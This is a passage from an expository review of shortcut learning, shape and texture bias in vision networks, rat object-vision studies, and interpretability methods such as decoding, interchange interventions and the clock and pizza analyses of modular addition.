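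Other results show that a network's architecture affects which features it relies on. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it (its availability). They made the more available feature less predictive and compared each network with the best possible classifier. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but a single layer of nonlinear units made networks rely too much on the more available feature, and adding layers strengthened this bias.

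They also derived a rule for wide networks with two layers. Let a be the strength of a feature in the input, and let μ be its average distance from the boundary between the categories, in standard deviations. Under some simplifying assumptions, a network with ReLU units (a common nonlinear type) is more sensitive to the feature for which this product is larger:

a × μ

For example, a feature with μ = 0.5 classifies 69% of examples correctly, and one with μ = 1.5 classifies 93%. If the weaker predictor has a = 4 and the stronger one has a = 1, the products aμ are 2 and 1.5, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker predictor. A linear network has no such bias, so the two networks can rank the same features differently.

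In images, a feature can be more available just because it is larger. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on pictures of a circle and a square, whose colours both helped predict the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. This may help explain why backgrounds and repainted surfaces influence CNNs so much.

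Architectures also differ in how strongly they rely on shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to four standard small-image datasets. ViTs relied on them most and CNNs least, with fully connected networks in between. Larger training steps also increased this reliance, so it does not depend on architecture alone. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the correct label rose.

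Some features are very easy for networks of different architectures to learn, but how much a network relies on them varies with its architecture and training. The results do not show whether CNNs and ViTs would differ in whether they use a local cue or a long-range one. To find out, researchers could train both on images where a small mark and the relation between two distant dots predict the label equally well. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) takes a related approach by looking for predictors of shortcut use within each family of models, including CNNs, ViTs and networks trained with captions.

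### Using networks to measure a rat's task

Researchers have also used networks to judge how much processing an animal's task requires. Vinken and Op de Beeck (2021), in *Using deep neural networks to evaluate object vision tasks in rats*, re-examined three experiments that seemed to show advanced object recognition in rats. They trained a linear classifier on the features from each layer of CNNs that had been trained on ImageNet. Each classifier learned from the rats' training images and was then tested on the rats' test images.

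In one experiment, rats learned to tell two objects apart in 14 combinations of size and viewing angle, then recognised them in 40 new ones. The first layer of a CNN was enough for almost perfect performance on this task, and even a classifier that used the raw pixels was right on 89% of the new images. The task therefore doesn't seem to require a representation of the object that stays the same when its appearance changes. A harder task, in which rats picked out videos of rats from videos of other moving objects, required the CNN's middle layers.

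These results show that the first task could be solved by simple means, but they don't show that the rats solved it that way. The rats did better on some sizes and angles than on others. The first layer accounted for only about 35–50% of this variation, while later layers accounted for more than 80%. This pattern is better evidence of the rats' strategy than their average accuracy is.

Schnell and colleagues (2023), in *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, used a CNN to choose the images in advance. Eleven rats and 45 people learned to distinguish two kinds of artificial object. The CNN's early layers did badly and its later layers did well on one set of test pairs, and the reverse was true on a second set. Rats were right on 56% of the first set and 65% of the second, whereas people did better on the first.

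This is strong evidence that rats and people used different strategies, although rats' poor eyesight may explain part of the difference. It is weaker evidence about which strategy the rats used, because the late convolutional layers matched the rats' results across all the test images better than the earliest layers did. All 13 layers together explained only 10% of the variation.

The answer also depends on the network's input. Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025), in *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, repeated the analysis of the two-object task with images closer to what a rat sees. They blurred the images, added noise, and shifted and tilted them to imitate the rat's head movements. The early layers of VGG-16 now performed close to chance, and the network matched the rats' accuracy only between its sixth and eighth layers. When masks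 hid parts of the objects, only the deepest layers came close to the rats' accuracy.

The estimated depth for the task thus rose from one layer in 2021 to at least six in 2025, although the rats' behaviour was the same. The newer estimate is more convincing because a rat has to recognise the image from its own eyes. But the number of layers a CNN needs only measures how hard the task is for a CNN. A task might need many convolutional layers just because it involves distant parts of the image, which a ViT could relate in a single layer.

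### Four systems that favour shape

Four systems that often name the shape in cue-conflict images raise the same difficulty. Their designs and training differ so much that the least demanding explanation is not the same for all of them. The explanations and tests below are proposals based on the evidence so far, not conclusions from the studies that measured the scores.

| System | Shape bias | Least demanding explanation | Result that would challenge it |
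|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs | 81% | It uses short contours | It solves most visual anagrams |
| ViT-22B | 87% | It matches the rough layout of familiar objects | It notices when one part moves from above another to below it |
| Imagen as a classifier | 99% | Noise and low resolution hide the texture | It still names the shape when the texture is coarse and the outline fine |
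| InternVL-Chat 1.1, with a prompt | Up to 72% | It has learned which names people give to familiar outlines | It extends a new name by shape to objects it has never seen |

The BagNets' partial success on repainted photographs and the weak anagram results support the proposed explanation for the ResNet-50. Anyone who claims that this network uses global shape would need new evidence.

ViT-22B can relate parts of an image that are farther apart, so short contours are a less obvious starting point for it. A stored layout might be just as easy for it to learn, especially from four billion images. Researchers could test this with the relational variants from the connected-line experiments. Moving one line should barely change the response of a system that compares rough layouts. A clear change would be evidence against simple matching, though it would not prove that the network represents relations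 as people do.

Imagen's result needs a different explanation, because the noise added during classification removes fine detail. The test in the table reverses the usual sizes of the outline and texture, so that noise damages the outline more than the texture. If Imagen followed the texture in this test, its score of 99% would mostly reflect which cue survived the noise.

The VLM's score may come mostly from its human training data. People usually name a thing by its kind, and kinds of object often have characteristic shapes, so captions could teach a network to associate names with shapes. To help test this, researchers could use a version of the "dax" task in which they show the model an invented object with an invented name, then ask which of several new objects has the same name, using the same wording for people and the model. If the model chose by shape, that would show it had learned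 more than a list of familiar names. It might have learned a general rule that names go with shapes, which children may also learn partly from language.

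## Can looking inside a network settle what its behaviour leaves open?

Behavioural tests ignore the intermediate values that a network computes between the picture and the answer, but anyone who has the network's weights can record all of them. These values can help show something the cue-conflict experiment left open, which is whether a network that answers "elephant" to a cat with elephant skin failed to detect the cat's outline or detected it but gave it little influence on its answer.

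### Shape information in networks that prefer texture

Hermann and colleagues, whose training experiments changed the shape bias, also looked for shape information inside AlexNet and ResNet-50. They kept the weights of the ImageNet-trained networks fixed and recorded the responses of several layers to the conflict images. They then trained a linear classifier, or decoder, to predict the shape category from these responses, and another to predict the texture. The table compares decoding accuracy at the end of the convolutional layers with the networks' own classifications, in percent. Chance accuracy for a decoder is 6.25%.

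| Network | Network's shape answers | Shape decoded | Network's texture answers | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.3 | 77.9 | 32.1 | 65.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 16.3 | 66.2 | 41.1 | 80.9 |

The networks labelled fewer than a fifth of the images by shape, but the decoders recovered the shape from about two thirds or more. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the decoders were trained on conflict images with 16 possible answers, while the networks were trained on ordinary photographs with 1,000 labels. Even so, both networks clearly encoded a good deal of information about shape. Decoding was less accurate in later layers, which suggested to Hermann and colleagues that the final layers remove shape information. The decoders might have recognised a cat from its ears alone, so the result does not show that the networks encoded global shape.

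Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of a network's units carry information about shape and how many about texture. They repainted photographs in five textures and paired images that shared either a shape (one photograph in two textures) or a texture (photographs of different things in the same texture). If a unit carries shape, its responses to the two images in a shape pair should be correlated. They added up these correlations over all the units, did the same for texture, and used the totals to divide the last stage's 2,048 units among shape, texture and a remainder.

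| Network | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 276 | 841 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-50, trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

The absolute numbers mean little. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches can't process a whole outline, yet the method assigns it nearly four fifths as many shape units as an ordinary ResNet-50. The change after training on repainted photographs is more informative, and it occurred almost entirely in the last two of the network's five stages.

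*Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023) extended this kind of analysis to many more architectures. It found that networks with more shape units had fewer texture units, and presented this as evidence that the two kinds of feature compete. If its method divides a fixed number of units, as Islam and colleagues' does, the method itself produces some of this trade-off.

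Islam and colleagues also trained a small add-on network to mark which pixels belong to an object, using only the fixed features of a ResNet-50. They measured the overlap between the marked area and the object's true area. With features from ImageNet training, the overlap was 79.8%, close to the 82.2% they got by training the whole network for the task. A texture-preferring network therefore holds most of the information needed to trace an outline. However, the add-on accounts for part of this result, since it reached 58.0% with the features of an untrained network.

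Training on repainted photographs greatly raises the shape bias, but it slightly lowered the overlap on ordinary photographs, to 76.4%. A network can therefore give the shape label far more often without encoding more information about outlines in ordinary photographs.

### Why decoding does not show use

A decoder is a separate classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal states. Its success shows that the researcher can read certain information from those states, but the network may not use that information. Suppose one unit registers an animal's outline and another its texture, and the final layer multiplies the texture unit by 1 and the outline unit by 0. A decoder can read the outline perfectly, but changing the outline unit will not change the network's answer.

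Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare decoding to working out a word from the ripples made by throwing its block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might manage it, but the pond does not represent the word. Following a common view in philosophy, they require three things of an internal state that represents a feature. It must carry information about the feature, which is all that decoding tests. It must also influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and it must be able to misrepresent the feature, as when a blurred elephant produces the state that normally goes with a cat.

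Islam and colleagues tried to go further by keeping only the units most specific to shape, or only those most specific to texture. The texture units gave better results in the ImageNet-trained network, and the shape units did in the network trained on repainted photographs. They conclude that the second network relies more on its shape units. But they got these results with newly trained add-ons that marked objects in the image, not with the network's own classification layer. The experiment therefore shows which units contain useful information about objects, but not which ones determine the network's answers.

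To test whether a network uses the information in an internal state, researchers have to change that state and observe the effect. Millière and Buckner describe several such experiments with Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to produce legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could decode the position of the pieces from the network's internal states. When they altered those states to represent a different position, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. In another experiment, by Hazineh and colleagues, the decoded position influenced the moves of deeper versions of the network but not those of shallow versions.

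### Swapping states between two inputs

Researchers can show that a state matters by changing it, but to make a claim about strategy they also have to specify what the state contributes. They can test such a claim by writing down the procedure they think the network follows and checking whether changes inside the network have the effects expected from that procedure. Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a small network that correctly adds three numbers.

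The proposed procedure adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. Researchers then guess which of the network's internal states corresponds to S, perhaps the activity of one hidden unit. For the input [1, 3, 5], the procedure gives S = 4 and an answer of 9. For [4, 5, 6], it gives S = 9 and an answer of 15.

The researcher now runs the network on [1, 3, 5] but replaces the activity of the chosen unit with its activity during the run on [4, 5, 6]. If the unit holds S, the network should add 9 and 5 and answer 14. This is not the correct answer for either input, so we would not expect it from a network that had only learned correct answers.

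Other hypotheses about the unit predict different outputs. The last column shows the predictions if the replacement comes from a run on [4, 5, 7].

| What the unit holds | Output after a swap from [4, 5, 6] | Output after a swap from [4, 5, 7] |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 14 | 14 |
| First number only | 12 | 12 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of all three numbers | 15 | 16 |
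| Nothing that affects the answer | 9 | 9 |

Swapping in a unit's value from a run on [4, 5, 6] can't show whether the unit holds the first number or the sum of the last two, but swapping in its value from a run on [4, 5, 7] can. So the choice of inputs matters as much here as in a behavioural test.

Millière and Buckner place this method in a framework called causal abstraction. In this framework, the proposed procedure is a high-level model with a few variables, and the network is a low-level model with very many. An alignment matches each variable to a set of units, and a translation converts their activity into a value of the variable. The procedure is a causal abstraction of the network if every change to the units has the same effect as the corresponding change to the variables. In Marr's terms, this tests a claim about the algorithm without requiring the network's physical parts to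 resemble the procedure.

Large networks rarely match a procedure perfectly, so researchers measure how often they do:

interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps with the predicted output) / (all swaps tested)

If 90 of 100 swaps produce the predicted output, the accuracy is 90%, and the procedure describes the network only approximately. Stanford AI Lab reports that a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still score below 100% on this measure. Such a network has solved the task differently from the proposed procedure.

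The same method could test whether a network uses shape. A researcher could show the network a cat with elephant skin and a bottle with elephant skin. In the cat run, the researcher would then replace the state from which a decoder reads shape with the corresponding state from the bottle run. If the network uses the information about the outline in that state, its score for "bottle" should rise and its score for "cat" should fall. If the decoder now reads "bottle" but the scores stay the same, the state contains information about shape that the network doesn't use. The scores are a better measure than the final answers, since a network that gives the outline a small weight might answer "elephant" both before and after the swap.

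Swaps could also add to the findings of Doshi and colleagues, who restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2. A swap between two chosen images could help show what information passes along a route, which blocking the route does not reveal.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition is also the best-known case in which networks seem to reach the same answers by different procedures. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock (10 + 3 = 1), but with 59 hours instead of 12. Many of the networks represented each number a as a point on a circle at angle wa, with coordinates (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers.

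The procedure called the clock adds the angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Calculating the coordinates of the summed angle requires multiplying the coordinates of the two numbers, which a standard transformer's attention mechanism can do.

The pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is at an angle of 15°, and doubling this gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. The network can get the answer from the midpoint without multiplying the inputs, using simple operations equivalent to taking absolute values.

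The two procedures give a candidate answer c these scores:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the clock score is always 1, while the pizza score depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On a 12-hour face, the pizza score is 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3. When the two hours are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the pizza score is 0 for every candidate answer. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that inputs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

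Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant value. Both answered every question correctly, but they differed on other measurements.

| Measurement | Standard attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 100% | 91% |

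Gradient symmetricity compares how the score responds to small changes in the internal representations of the two inputs. The pizza procedure uses only the midpoint of the two representations, so the responses should be the same. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one input depends on the other input. Distance irrelevance is the average spread of the correct answer's score among input pairs the same distance apart, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if distance determines the score, as in the pizza procedure.

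Measuring gradient symmetricity and removing circles require access to the network's internal workings. Distance irrelevance needs only the output scores, so the networks differed in their behaviour too, though not in their final answers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that behaviour can reveal "signatures" of particular algorithms, especially in unusual cases and in the way performance breaks down. The pizza network has such a signature. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles, it failed at particular distances between the inputs, whereas the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance. They knew which errors to look for because they already had a proposed mechanism.

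### Is it one algorithm or two?

Two later papers dispute that these networks use different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes the clock and the pizza as two versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem shows when a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the trained networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates close together on its circle, and the groups jointly pick out one answer. This holds whether a group adds angles or finds midpoints.

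Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the supposed clock networks also use midpoints. They examined all the units that share a circle as a group, in hundreds of trained networks and in two released by Zhong and colleagues. In both the supposed clock networks and the pizza networks, the inputs to the first layer of units after attention formed a flat disc, as expected under the pizza procedure. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these inputs in the released networks. Both kinds of network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a distinguishing feature of the pizza procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

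This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network are more alike than their original names suggest, although the released networks differ clearly in gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. The remaining dispute is partly about how large a difference must be to count as a different algorithm. In the terms of McCracken and colleagues, the networks share a strategy even if one multiplies and the other averages. But that difference could be decisive for someone who wants to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

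A claim that a network and people share a strategy therefore has to specify the level of detail. "Both use shape" may be true even if "both represent one part as being above another" is false. Researchers could inspect every weight in the tiny modular-addition networks, yet they still disagreed about what the networks were doing.

### Several explanations can pass the same test

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the results of the interventions. Suppose the state in the three-number example consists of several units, and every swap gives the output the procedure predicts. The units may hold the sum of the first two numbers, or they may hold the two numbers separately, with a later layer adding all three at once. Swapping the whole state carries both 4 and 5 into the other run, so the answer is 14 in either case. Swapping only some of the units might distinguish the two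 explanations, if the researcher knew which ones to choose.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) examines how common this problem is in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. The explanation was generally not unique. Different circuits (sets of connected units) reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal tests for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it. The problem resembles the failures of model recovery, in which the wrong model predicts the data as well as the one that generated it.

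*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons in pretrained language models answering ordinary questions. Researchers commonly disable a neuron either by setting its activity to zero or by resampling, which replaces its activity with activity from another input. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

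Such a conflict can arise when a neuron's activity is always about 5 and later layers depend on receiving that value. Setting the activity to zero then disrupts the network, while resampling replaces one 5 with another and changes nothing. The network needs the neuron to be active, but the neuron carries no information about the input, so it looks essential in the first test and irrelevant in the second.

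*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which conclusions each kind of evidence can support, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a decoder can predict refusal from a layer, the layer contains information associated with refusal. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal for the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work on new kinds of prompt.

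Explanations that a set of tests can't tell apart form an equivalence class. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, and only a test with a magnet distinguishes them. The choice of inputs can also leave explanations indistinguishable. If the tone of a set of texts always changes with their topic, researchers can't tell which of the two an internal state represents.

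Ordinary photographs create this problem for shape and texture. Copying an internal state from the network's run on an elephant photograph into its run on a cat photograph may transfer the outline, the texture or both, and any of these could change the answer to "elephant". Swapping experiments therefore need conflict images too, which raises the same doubts about style transfer.

Having more than one explanation left is a problem only if they give different answers to the question at hand. Williams and colleagues argue that a network has no single correct division into parts, just as a biologist can study an animal's organs, cells or molecules, none of which is the true level. Explanations at different levels can all be right. In both surviving explanations of the three-number example, the state carries the information the network needs about the first two numbers, so the swaps establish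 that. The explanations differ on when the addition happens, so a claim about the order of the steps would need further evidence.

### The human half of the comparison

Even a complete account of a network would not settle whether it shares a strategy with people, because that also depends on how people do the task. Millière and Buckner note that swapping a network's internal states gives researchers more control than neuroscientists can currently hope to have over brains. No experimenter can take the brain state that represents a bottle's outline and insert it while the person is looking at a cat. Researchers instead infer the human strategy, largely from errors, response times and other behaviour.

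The claim that a network and people use the same procedure is therefore no more certain than the claim about people. Suppose psychologists are 70% sure that people add two-digit numbers by carrying. If an intervention then proves that a network adds by carrying, the probability that people and the network share this procedure is still only 70%. Only a better experiment with people could raise it.

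The methods also require the weights, which outside researchers lack for many leading systems. Researchers can examine the internals of a smaller public model instead, but they then need evidence that the private system works the same way, and most of the evidence they can collect about that system is behavioural.
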